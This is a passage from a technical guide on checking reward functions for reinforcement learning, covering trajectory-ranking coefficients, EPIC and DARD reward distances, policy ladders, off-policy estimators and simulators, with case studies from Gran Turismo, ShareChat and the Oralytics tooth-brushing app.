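Other researchers use the coefficient to evaluate methods for producing rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied it to machine-written rewards, using 500 trajectories saved at different stages of an agent's training. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares five methods of learning rewards on three simulated bodies. Its own method scored highest on walking (0.72) and standing (0.63), but on running it scored 0.60 while three others scored above 0.8. In both studies the reference ranking came from a known reward, so the results show how well the methods recover that reward, but not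 how well they would match people's rankings.

A team can also train a reward to score well on the coefficient. The coefficient changes only when a pair switches order, which gives an optimiser nothing to follow in between. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, replace it with a smooth version, the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

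Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two examples, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. Raising α brings the formula closer to the original count. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, a single mislabelled pair can have only a limited effect. Rewards trained this way matched or beat rewards trained with the standard loss on three simulated control tasks. A team using this method has to keep some rankings out of training for testing, because a high coefficient on the training pairs only shows that the optimiser worked.

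### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Earlier work compared a candidate with another reward function instead of with people. Gleave and colleagues developed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It uses a sample of transitions, which are single steps where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The first step removes any Φ terms by replacing each reward with

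C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The capitals S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E averages over the draws. Adding Φ terms to the reward lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s). The average reward for leaving s falls by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The average for leaving s′ likewise cancels Φ(s′), and the last term removes any constant.

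The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards across the sampled transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying a reward by ten does not change the distance, because correlation does not depend on scale. Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at about 0.71 and opposite ones at 1.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a moving point has to get round a wall. They learned four rewards from synthetic data, measured each one's distance from the true reward, and trained agents on them. An agent trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.2.

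| How they learned the reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| From numerical reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 |
| From preferences between trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 |
| From demonstrations, using states only | 0.57 | −27.3 |
| From demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 |

They also prove that a small distance limits how much return the agent can lose by training on the candidate instead of the true reward. The limit is proportional to the distance times 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 when γ is 0.99, so it is loose unless the distance is tiny. It also grows when the sample contains few of the transitions that the trained agents would make.

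*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no rank correlation between EPIC distance and the trained agent's benchmark score across rewards that language models had written and revised. The correlation was −0.08 on ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of movement tasks. Revision improved the agents without bringing the rewards any closer to the reference. These findings are compatible with the more encouraging maze results. The maze rewards ranged from nearly perfect to very poor, whereas all the language-model methods produced rewards much closer to the reference than random rewards were. EPIC may separate sensible rewards from nonsense without being able to rank the sensible ones. The benchmark study also sampled its transitions from a competent policy, so the sample left out most of the mistakes an agent makes while learning.

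A more basic problem is that EPIC needs a reference reward, and a team that had the true reward would use it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, acknowledge that without a true reward EPIC can compare or group learned rewards but can't show that any of them is correct. Gleave and colleagues had suggested that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right, because several methods arrived at the same answer. That argument is weak if all the methods learned from the same flawed data.

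#### Keeping the comparison to possible events

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates the reward on moves that could never happen, such as a home robot jumping across a room in one step. A hand-written formula may still give sensible values for such moves, but a learned reward can return almost any number because its training data included nothing like them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, which instead uses a model of how the world changes to draw next states that the agent could plausibly reach from s and s′. The rest of the calculation follows EPIC.

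On a simulated robot arm, EPIC measured a distance from the true reward of 0.165 for a reward learned from preferences and 0.182 for one learned from numerical labels. Agents trained on these rewards scored 33 and 82 respectively, so EPIC ranked them in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050, although that small gap doesn't indicate how much worse the first agent would perform. DARD also relies on the environment behaving the same way after deployment. It did poorly on the maze, where neighbouring steps earn almost identical rewards and slight noise in a learned reward outweighs the real differences.

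These distances seem most useful once a team has deployed a reward it trusts. Wulfe and colleagues propose, but do not test, this use for a company that regularly retrains its reward on new data. Before release, the company would measure the distance between the new reward and the deployed one on the deployed reward's validation data. A small distance would support going ahead, while a large one would be a reason to inspect the cases where the two differ. However, a small distance would also mean that the new reward has kept most of the old one's faults, and a team that changed the reward on purpose should expect a large distance.

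### Testing a reward on a ladder of policies

Teams often have examples marked only as better or worse, with nothing in between. A poor reward can pass a test on such examples because it only has to separate the very good from the mediocre. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Ou and colleagues fill this gap with a ranked series of computer-generated policies. They call the resulting score the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC).

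1. Train a policy to imitate the rejected examples. This is the bottom rung.
2. Use the preferred examples to estimate how valuable each action would be to an expert.
3. Shift the bottom policy towards the more valuable actions in small steps, saving several versions on the way. Each step multiplies an action's probability by exp(Â/α) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Â is the action's estimated advantage over the policy's average choice, and a larger α makes the step smaller.
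4. Run every saved policy from the starting states in the data and total the candidate's reward for each.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between those totals and the order of the rungs, then average it over the starting states.

If the value estimates are exact, each rung is provably better than the one below. A good reward should therefore give higher totals to higher rungs and score near 1.

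Wang and colleagues tried this on DoorKey, a grid game where the agent fetches a key and opens a door, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running body. For each, they built five rewards: the true one, the true one with Φ terms added, one with a small bonus for an unrelated goal, one with a large bonus for an unrelated goal, and one that carries no information.

| Reward | DoorKey, trajectory coefficient | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, trajectory coefficient | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
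|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| With Φ terms | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| No information | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

Four of the five rewards, including both with a distracting bonus, got the maximum score on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, while PPAC distinguished between them. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing pairs is too coarse. Their test was a little unfair to the trajectory coefficient, which had examples from only two policies, an expert and a half-trained agent. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a wider mix, with which the coefficient might also have detected the bonuses.

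It's also unclear whether the small bonus should have scored so low. If the agent's best plan is the same with or without the bonus, the reward is harmless in that task, and a PPAC of 0.64 is a false alarm.

PPAC is described as a training-free method and avoids reinforcement learning on the candidates, but the team still has to train the imitators and needs somewhere safe to run them. It assumes that all the preferred examples come from one expert who acts optimally. The results also depend on how the team builds the ladder. When Wang and colleagues took the rungs from a different imitation method, the true reward and the small bonus both scored 0.98 on HalfCheetah.

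### Filtering machine-written rewards in Gran Turismo

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system for choosing rewards that includes the alignment check. The benchmark was GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, whose reward experts had spent a long time refining. The new system started from a one-sentence request to win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport.

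In each round, a language model writes ten reward functions. The filter scores them against stored preferences between driving clips and keeps the best five. The score is a simpler version of the coefficient, calculated as agreements minus disagreements, all divided by the number of pairs. The filter compares average reward per step because the clips differ in length. The system then trains an agent on each of the five rewards. A second model, which can interpret video, compares all ten pairs of agents and picks a winner. The system adds the ten new preferences to the stored set. A person comments on the winner, and the language model uses the comments to write the next ten reward functions.

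Training GT Sophy fully takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each agent in a round gets a fifth of that training, so the filter could save roughly ten days of machine time by discarding five candidates.

Ma and colleagues ran the process ten times, with four rounds each, and fully trained the final choice. They also ran a version that wrote and trained one reward per round, and another in which a language model's comments replaced the person's. Each final agent started last in races against 19 built-in drivers. To count as valid, it could not exceed the worst values for collisions and time off the track among five GT Sophy agents.

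| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents, out of 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Finished higher than GT Sophy on average | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The full system did best, but the filter probably contributed little. Ma and colleagues checked how well the coefficient predicts which of two rewards will produce the preferred agent, and it was clearly better than guessing only with about 100 preferences. The filter had none in the first round, 10 in the second and 30 by the fourth. With ten preferences, a reward that orders clips at random has about a 5% chance of agreeing with eight or more of them, if the answers are independent. Among ten such rewards, there is a 43% chance that at least one will. More of the benefit probably came from training five agents per round and picking the best.

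The preferences were reasonably good. Ten people who knew the game judged some of the same pairs and agreed with one another 79% of the time, while the video model agreed with them 74% of the time. On the coefficient's scale, 79% agreement is about 0.57. A team that pools rankings from several reviewers shouldn't expect any reward to score close to 1, and can use the reviewers' agreement with each other as a realistic ceiling.

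### Behaviour that nobody ranked

A ranking can test a reward only on the behaviour it includes, but an agent trained on that reward seeks whatever behaviour earns the most, ranked or not. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.02 on transitions from an agent moving at random, smaller than for any of the four learned rewards, and almost zero on transitions from an expert. Yet an agent trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, about as bad as one trained on the worst learned reward. The distance rose to 0.40 only when the sample mixed random and expert moves, because the agent then sometimes got past a wall in the maze and strayed from the direct route.

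Mirage is an artificial trap, but ordinary data can have the same kind of gap. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of driving records with no collisions, on which two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions would look identical, even if one rewards crashing. Wang and colleagues likewise say that a high PPAC score certifies a reward only within the range of the trajectories supplied.

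The size of this problem depends on how much the agent can do. The booking app has five messages, and a reviewer can rank them all for several kinds of user. But there are 78,125 possible week-long sequences of messages, so the ranking could still miss damage that builds up over a week. Nobody can list all the possible behaviours of a robot or a language model, and reviewers will see only a tiny fraction of them.

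Reviewers can also be wrong about behaviour they have seen. Someone ranking the app's messages may put the joke above the repair reminder without knowing that the reminder brings in twice as many bookings. A reward that reproduces this ranking would get a coefficient of 1 and still fail the action-level check. When the two checks conflict and the outcome data are sound, the team should trust the outcome data for anything those data measure. Rankings are more useful for qualities that the outcome data don't cover, such as whether a message is misleading.

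Adding new kinds of behaviour to the ranking helps more than adding more of the same. A team can write deliberately bad examples, such as a car that circles a checkpoint forever or an app that sends false safety warnings, and check that the candidate ranks them last. It can also train a small agent on the candidate and have people rank what that agent does. *CriticHack* (2026) tests robot rewards that a model computes from images. It trains policies on each reward and measures the results with simulator data that the reward model never receives. It also trains a second set of policies on actual task completion, using the same starting policy, learning algorithm and training budget. This comparison helps distinguish a faulty reward from a failure of training.

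## Predicting outcomes from logged decisions

A reward can pass all of these checks and still produce a disappointing policy, so the next step is to predict how each trained policy would affect users. A company that has been sending notifications for months already has much of the evidence it needs. If its old system chose messages partly at random, some users got the message a new policy would have picked for them. Off-policy evaluation uses those users' bookings to estimate how each candidate policy would perform.

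1. Sort the log by date. Keep the earlier part for training and the later part for evaluation.
2. For each candidate reward, calculate the reward of every decision in the earlier part, and train a policy on those rewards with the algorithm planned for release.
3. Freeze the policy. For each decision in the later part, work out the probability that the policy would have given to the message the user got.
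4. Use those probabilities to estimate every target and guardrail outcome under the policy.
5. Write the estimates in one row of a table with their margins of error, then repeat for the next candidate.

This table has no column for the candidate's own reward because scores under different rewards can't be compared. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) likewise represents a policy's value as a list with one number per objective. Since there may be no policy that is best on every objective, it proposes learning a varied set of policies and letting a person choose among them.

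The table also needs a row for the current policy and one for sending everyone the best single message. Lee and colleagues generated data in which users did not differ in any way that mattered, so personalisation could not help. A personalised policy still beat random choice by 11.6%, because it had learned which messages were better overall. Its advantage disappeared against the best single message. That message can be hard to identify, though. In 31% of their runs, the message that did best in the training data was not the best in the evaluation data.

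### Four estimators on one small log

Suppose the booking app's old policy sent a repair reminder to 80% of users who had recently searched for a repair and to 20% of other users, choosing at random within each group. The rest got a joke. The new policy would send everyone the reminder. The invented log contains these records.

| Users | Number | Chance of a reminder | Reminders sent | Bookings after a reminder |
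|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched recently | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 40 |
| Did not search | 1,000 | 20% | 210 | 2 |

Of the 1,010 users who got a reminder, 42 (4.2%) booked. This overestimates the new policy's booking rate because the old policy sent most of its reminders to people who were already looking for a repair. If the true booking rates after a reminder are 5% for those people and 1% for everyone else, the new policy's rate is 3%.

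**Inverse propensity scoring** corrects the imbalance by giving more weight to decisions that the old policy rarely made. Each record gets the weight w = π(a|s)/π₀(a|s), where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the old and new policies give to action a in state s. The estimate is

V = (1/n) Σ w·y

where y is the outcome and n is the number of records. A reminder to a non-searcher has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so it stands in for five such users, while a reminder to a searcher has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Jokes get zero, because the new policy never sends them. The estimate is (40 × 1.25 + 2 × 5)/2,000 = 3.0%. Landing exactly on the true value is luck, but the method is right on average. To see why, write q(s,a) for the expected outcome of action a in state s. The old policy takes action a with probability π₀(a|s), so the average of w·y in that state is

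Σ π₀(a|s) × [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] × q(s,a) = Σ π(a|s) q(s,a)

where both sums run over the actions. The right-hand side is the average outcome under the new policy.

**The self-normalised version** divides by the total weight instead of by n. By chance, the old policy sent 210 reminders to non-searchers instead of the expected 200, so the weights add up to 2,050 and the estimate is 60/2,050 = 2.9%. The difference matters more for common outcomes. If every user kept notifications switched on, inverse propensity scoring would estimate the rate at 102.5%, while the self-normalised version would give 100%. Self-normalising introduces a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

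**The direct method** fits a model q̂(s,a) that predicts the outcome, then averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. A model that used searches as well as messages would predict 5.0% and 0.95% for the two groups, giving an estimate of 3.0%. Without searches, the model would predict 4.2% for everyone, repeating the original mistake.

**The doubly robust estimator** starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

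V = (1/n) Σ [q̂(s,π) + w·(y − q̂(s,a))]

Here q̂(s,π) is the model's average prediction under the new policy. With the poor model, the weighted bookings come to 60 and the weighted predictions to 85.2. Dividing the shortfall of 25.2 by 2,000 users gives 1.26 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 4.16% to 2.90%. The estimator is right on average if either the probabilities or the model is correct. A team that ran the randomisation knows the probabilities, so a better model only reduces the noise. Rawat recommends fitting the model on different records from those it scores, so that overfitting doesn't bias the estimate.

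All four formulas treat each message as a separate decision. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that such estimates capture only immediate reward. For the app, these estimates predict the result if the new policy chose one message and the old policy chose all the later ones, so they would miss users growing tired of reminders. To evaluate a whole week, the team would multiply seven weights together. If the old policy picked from five messages at random, only one user in 78,125 would have received any particular sequence, so 100,000 users would supply about one match. In a small test model, Rawat calculated that the variance of the combined weight grew from 2.8 after 4 steps to 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64.

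### What the log has to contain

The first requirement is the probability that the system would choose each logged action. The system should save this probability when it acts, because reconstructing it months later means guessing how an old model behaved. Many production systems always choose the highest-scoring action, so their logs contain nothing about what the other actions would have done for the same user.

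The second is overlap, which means the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Very small chances are also a problem, because if the old policy sent a message with probability 0.1%, a single booking after that message counts as a thousand bookings. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend running these estimates on a randomised slice of traffic, even a small one, instead of on heavily skewed operational logs.

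A simple test for overlap is to average the weights, which should come to about 1. (In the example they average 1.025.) If the new policy would send 30% of users a message that is not in the log, the average will be about 0.7. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with the self-normalised estimator in this case. Because the estimator divides by the total weight, an optimiser can raise the estimate by moving the policy towards actions that are not in the log.

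The third requirement is to split the records by time. A random split would let a policy train on burst pipes from a cold week in December and then be tested on the same week. After release, the policy will work with later users, so the evaluation records should come after the training records. With a 30-day target, the team should also leave a 30-day gap between the two parts. Otherwise one booking could count as the outcome of both a training message on 20 March and an evaluation message on 2 April. As in the action-level check, the last messages also need a full 30 days of follow-up.

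### How small a difference the log can show

Suppose the old policy chose among five messages with equal probability, the log contains 100,000 decisions, and 5% of them led to a booking. A new policy that picks one message for each user will match the logged choice about a fifth of the time, leaving about 20,000 useful records. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/20,000) = 0.154 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.30 points, either way.

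A 1% relative gain would raise the booking rate from 5% to 5.05%, but the margin of error is six times as large as that gain. Shrinking the margin to 0.05 percentage points would take about 3.7 million decisions. The doubly robust estimator helps, but bookings are hard to predict, and a model that explained 10% of their variation would shrink the margin by only 5%.

The team can still detect large differences. In the table near the start, one policy had 8 bookings per 1,000 messages and the other had 11. On this log, the difference of 3 would have a margin of error of about 1.9, so the team could be fairly confident that the second policy was better. Guardrails are harder to check because the events are rare. An estimate of 3.5 opt-outs per 1,000 would have an interval from 2.7 to 4.3, so the team couldn't confirm that the policy meets a limit of 4.

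Teams should calculate an interval for the difference between two candidates directly, instead of checking whether their separate intervals overlap. Policies trained on similar rewards often choose the same message for a user, and such users cancel out of the comparison. If two policies agree on 90% of users, the margin on their difference is about 0.14 points, compared with 0.44 if they never agree. Even the smaller margin is too wide to detect a gain of 0.05.

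Lee and colleagues ran into this limit at Thumbtack. With about five messages and one log, they found that no candidate reward led to a policy clearly better than the existing one. They warn that in this situation even the right reward may produce a gain too small to detect offline.

### The best of ten looks better than it is

Each estimate contains random error, so choosing the highest one favours candidates whose errors happened to be positive. If ten candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest estimate will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the truth. In the example, all ten policies have a true booking rate of 5%, but the selected one appears to have 5.24%, so the team would report a relative gain of nearly 5% when there was none. With fifty candidates, the excess rises to about 2.25 standard errors. It is smaller when the policies make similar choices,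 because their errors are then correlated.

The most reliable remedy is to divide the evaluation log again, choose the winner on one part and estimate its results on the other. Rawat calls evaluation on data that played no part in the choice "honest". Splitting the log removes the bias from the reported figure but doesn't improve the choice, and using half the log widens the margin of error from 0.30 to 0.43 points. A team can also demand stronger evidence when there are more candidates. With ten, it can replace each 95% interval with a 99.5% interval, which also widens the margin to 0.43 points.

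If the ten estimates vary about as much as their standard errors predict, the ranking is mostly noise, and the team should choose based on guardrails or simplicity. Rejecting weak candidates with the earlier checks also reduces the bias, since those checks don't use these estimates.

The same thing can happen within a single policy. The direct method predicts the outcome of each message for a user, picks the message with the highest prediction and reports that prediction as the expected result. In Lee and colleagues' data where personalisation had no benefit, it estimated gains of up to 32% over the best single message with twenty messages to choose from. The doubly robust estimate was close to zero with three messages and about 6 points below zero with twenty.

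In Rawat's survey of deployed systems, improvements measured against live controls ranged from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, while those from simulations and historical data ranged from tens of percent to over 100%. These were different systems, so the gap doesn't measure the bias in offline estimates. Still, a team whose best candidate shows a 30% gain offline should first look for a mistake.

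### Narrow intervals around wrong answers

A confidence interval measures how much an estimate would vary with a different sample, but not the error from a model that is wrong in the same way every time. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with public click records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer, which had shown visitors three of about 80 items. They used each estimator to predict the click rate of one of the retailer's own policies, whose recorded rate was 0.42%.

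The direct method gave an interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the recorded click rate. The methods that use weights gave intervals that included it, but these were about twenty times as wide. They spanned about 0.8 percentage points, nearly twice the click rate itself, and an interval that wide can include the recorded rate even when the estimate is poor.

The recorded rate is also less certain than this comparison suggests. The sample had about 10,000 impressions, and if the 0.42% comes from a sample of that size, it is based on roughly 42 clicks. Its 95% interval would then run from about 0.29% to 0.55%, which contains the direct method's entire range. The ZOZOTOWN result is therefore only weak evidence that the direct method was wrong.

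The forest-cover data provide a better test because every plot has a label, so the true accuracy of any policy is known. For a policy whose accuracy was 72.9%, the direct method gave an interval of 67.9% to 68.8%. The weighted methods gave intervals about six times as wide, which contained the true accuracy. In a separate simulation, the direct method's error stayed near 0.10 as the log grew from 500 records to 50,000, because more data does not fix a model that leaves out something important.

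Lee and colleagues found that a carelessly computed confidence interval could make every candidate look significantly better when none was. They recommend the percentile bootstrap, which draws many new logs of the same size from the original, with replacement, recalculates the estimate on each, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of those estimates.

### Rewards that tie until the agent learns online

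Some agents keep learning after release, and one reward may teach them faster than another. Lee and colleagues test for this by replaying the log, since an estimate for a finished policy can't show it. They start with an untrained agent and go through the records in order. For each record, the agent chooses a message. If its choice matches the logged message, the agent receives the reward and learns from it. Otherwise, it skips the record.

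One study compared two rewards that favoured the same actions. The agent received one after every event and the other after only 10% of events. Policies trained on the full log were equally good under both rewards. Early in the replay, the agent with the frequent reward led by 50 percentage points. In a second simulation, built with public software, the agent with the frequent reward got about three-quarters of the way from random choice to the best possible policy. The agent with the infrequent reward got about two-fifths of the way.

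Batch evaluation correctly showed a tie, since both rewards eventually lead to the same policy. The two are equivalent for a team that plans to train once on a large log and then freeze the policy. The choice between them matters for an agent that starts from scratch or has to adapt to new messages. Lee and colleagues advise choosing the reward that gives feedback most often among those that pass the action-level check, and keeping the simplest comparable reward as a fallback. Without the check, a team could choose a frequent reward that favours the wrong messages, and the agent would learn to send them sooner.

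Replay also discards about four-fifths of the records when there are five messages, so Lee and colleagues trust the order of the learning curves but not the size of the gaps. At Thumbtack, the agent again learned faster with the frequent reward, though the intervals overlapped. In a later live trial, adding a signal based on app sessions roughly tripled the share of users who gave the agent any non-zero reward, without changing which messages it favoured. The trial's main business result was flat, which Lee and colleagues attribute to messages performing much alike in the segment that produced most conversions. The trial therefore doesn't show whether faster learning had any benefit.

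#### Budgeting for the delay

The choice of reward also affects how long a live test takes, because the reward's delay adds to the enrolment time and the target's 30 days. A test needs about 3 million users in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a rise in bookings from 5% to 5.05%. Enrolling them takes 30 days at 200,000 users a day. A 7-day reward delay and the 30-day target bring the total to 67 days. Doubling the traffic would shorten the test by 15 days, and switching to a same-day reward would shorten it by 7. The longer wait can still be worthwhile, because a same-day signal can be misleading, as Thumbtack's was.

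### Picking the reward that separates good policies from bad

In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) use off-policy evaluation to choose the reward function. They estimate the returns of a known good policy and a known bad policy under each candidate reward. They then standardise the returns, so that rewards on different scales can be compared, and select the reward with the largest gap between the two policies.

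Singh and colleagues tried this on Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, with four candidate rewards. The chosen reward had a gap of about −0.0000000000000001, so the good policy scored slightly lower than the bad one. The other gaps were about as small. Differences of that size are rounding errors in computer arithmetic, so the experiment gives no basis for choosing any of the four. Singh and colleagues chose the reward using a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and was 0.00004 here.

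The second test used a NASA simulator in which a person tracks a target, watches gauges, manages fuel and answers radio calls while an agent decides which task to automate. One candidate reward function penalised bad performance, another rewarded good performance, and a third combined the two.

| Reward | Gap between good and bad policies | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 2.10 | 0.64 |
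| Payments only | 2.17 | 0.62 |
| Combined | 2.14 | 0.65 |

Under the stated rule, Singh and colleagues would have chosen the payments-only reward, but they chose the combined reward because it scored highest on the divergence measures. The gaps differ little anyway relative to the standard deviations of the policies' scores, which were 0.3 to 0.5. The bad policy acted at random, so any sensible reward should score a trained agent higher.

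They then tested an agent trained on the combined reward with 19 people. Compared with a rule-based assistant, the agent reduced average tracking error from 26.2 to 24.1 pixels and response time on gauges and lights from 12.4 to 9.1 seconds, but failures in fuel management rose from 5.4% to 10.2%. No participant used an agent trained on either rejected reward, so the study can't show whether the selection method picked the best reward.

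A more basic weakness is that a reward can separate an excellent policy from a terrible one and still rank the policies in between incorrectly, as the ladder tests in the previous section showed. A team with trustworthy examples of good and bad policies could use this comparison to quickly reject a reward that puts them in the wrong order, but the size of the gap between their scores is a poor reason to prefer one reward to another.

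### ShareChat's pessimistic weight selection

At ShareChat, an Indian social media company, Jeunen and colleagues searched for the best weights instead of comparing a short list. The company's short-video apps predict nine signals for each video, such as whether the user will like it, share it or end the session, and rank videos by a weighted sum of these predictions. The apps use the weights to rank videos, not to train an agent, but choosing them is much like choosing weights for a reward.

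The company gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights and recorded their behaviour for three weeks. Jeunen and colleagues then looked for the weights with the highest pessimistic estimate, meaning the lower end of the confidence interval. Suppose one set of weights has an estimated booking rate of 5.4% ± 0.5 and another has 5.2% ± 0.1. The method selects the second because its lower end is 5.1%, compared with 4.9% for the first. This guards against the selection bias described above, since estimates that are too high by chance often come from small amounts of data. It also favours weights close to those already tried, so it may miss a large change that would have worked.

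Because weights vary continuously, no user will have had exactly the proposed combination. Jeunen and colleagues instead count users with similar weights, and count the closer ones more heavily. A wider definition of "similar" uses more data but makes it harder to distinguish the new weights from the old.

The second is that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when a few heavily weighted records dominate. In simulations with five weights, they fell short of their stated 95% coverage with samples of up to about 10,000. Jeunen and colleagues replace the number of records N with

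Ñ = 1 + N(E − 1)/E

where E is the effective sample size, a measure of how many records really contribute. In their best version, E is 1 divided by the largest share of the weighted total that comes from any one record. If a single user supplies half the total, E is 2 and the interval becomes about twice as wide. If the largest share is a twentieth, it widens by about 5%. The correction reduced the sample needed for reliable intervals by up to 60 times.

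They also prefer to draw the trial weights from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the current weights, and advise against drawing them uniformly from a range. With eight weights, only about a sixth of uniform draws have every weight within the middle 80% of its range. Most of the data would come from combinations far from the current settings, and would help little in predicting the effects of modest changes.

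ShareChat wanted to increase retention, but offline estimates of it were too noisy to use. Even with 4.5 million users, the interval allowed for an increase of up to 300%. The team therefore optimised a proxy, a combination of metrics that past A/B tests had shown to be a sensitive indicator of the company's goals. Live tests of the chosen weights on two apps gave these 95% intervals for the change.

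| Outcome | App A, 6.4 million users | App B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Next-day retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the app | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |

As predicted, the weights raised the proxy they were optimised for on both apps. Retention, which the company cared about more, rose slightly on B and showed no clear change on A. Retention here means opening the app the next day, which is itself an early sign of whether users will stay.

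### Estimating outcomes that arrive late

Off-policy evaluation can estimate a late outcome directly if the log is old enough to contain it, but late outcomes are noisy. In *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024) reduce the noise by using early signals, without assuming that these signals fully explain the late outcome. They split the expected late outcome into a part that the early signals predict and a part that also depends on the action.

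To see how this helps, return to the log with five equally likely messages and a new policy that always sends the reminder. Ordinary weighting gives reminder records a weight of 5 and discards the rest. Now suppose 5% of users asked for a price quote, and 40% of those had received the reminder. The new method gives every user who asked for a quote a weight of 0.4 × 5 = 2, whichever message they got, and every other user a weight of about 0.95. It uses all the records, and no weight is extreme. The estimate is

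V = (1/n) Σ [w(s,z)·(y − ĥ(s,a,z)) + ĥ(s,π)]

where z is the early signals, w(s,z) is the new weight, and ĥ is a model of the late outcome that takes account of the action. ĥ(s,π) is the model's average prediction under the new policy.

The estimate is right on average if the early signals capture the action's whole effect on the late outcome, or if the model correctly predicts the differences between actions that the signals miss. The first condition would fail for messages that bring in many quotes but few bookings, as in the surrogate paradox. The model then has to predict the missed differences correctly, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

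In simulations with very noisy late outcomes, Saito and colleagues identified the better of two policies about 85% of the time with their method and 79% with the doubly robust estimator. When the policies were nearly equal, with true values of 0.82 and 0.79, the figures were 65% and 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The real-world test in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* involved three recommendation policies and about four million users of a music streaming service. The method used signals from the first week to predict streams in the third. The doubly robust estimator's squared errors were 9% to 15% higher than the method's. The improvement is useful but modest, and Saito and colleagues don't report whether either method ranked the three policies correctly. They also measured "long-term" results after only 21 days, compared with the booking app's 30-day window. Over longer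 periods, the link between early signals and late outcomes may change, for example if people want different music in different seasons.

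## Predicting outcomes in a simulator

Off-policy evaluation needs a log, which a new health app may not have. Even a large log helps little when users tire of messages over several weeks, or when the agent keeps learning after release and so has no finished policy to evaluate. In these cases, a team can build a simulator, a program that receives the agent's action and generates a user's response.

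1. Fit models of user behaviour to earlier data, such as how often a person brushes their teeth on weekday mornings.
2. List what the data leave open, such as how quickly people tire of messages, and build a version of the simulator for each plausible answer.
3. In each version, train an agent on each candidate reward. If the agent will learn after release, start it with only the knowledge it will have on the first day.
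4. Repeat every run many times with new random draws, recording the same target and guardrail outcomes for each candidate.
5. Compare the candidates within each version, then check whether their order changes from one version to another.

Repeating each simulation matters because an agent that learns as it goes can end up with quite different policies by chance. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows that under some common bandit algorithms, a fraction of repeated trials would find that a treatment helps and another fraction would find that it harms, no matter how many people took part. A team that ran only one simulation per candidate reward could choose one because of a lucky run.

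### A reward that charges for messages

The developers of Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, have published most of this process. Twice a day, before the user usually brushes, an agent decides whether to send a message, such as feedback on recent brushing. A toothbrush with sensors then measures brushing quality, Q. Q is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the number spent pressing too hard, capped at 180.

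The team wanted to raise Q, but decided not to use it alone as the reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain that too many messages may annoy users, who then stop responding. The agent is a contextual bandit, so it ignores such delayed effects. A more complex agent could try to learn them, but each user would supply only 140 noisy decisions, and the team expected that to be too few. It put its own estimate of the harm into the reward instead:

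R = Q − C

C is 0 if the agent sends nothing. If it sends a message,

C = ξ₁·1[B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂·1[Ā > 0.8]

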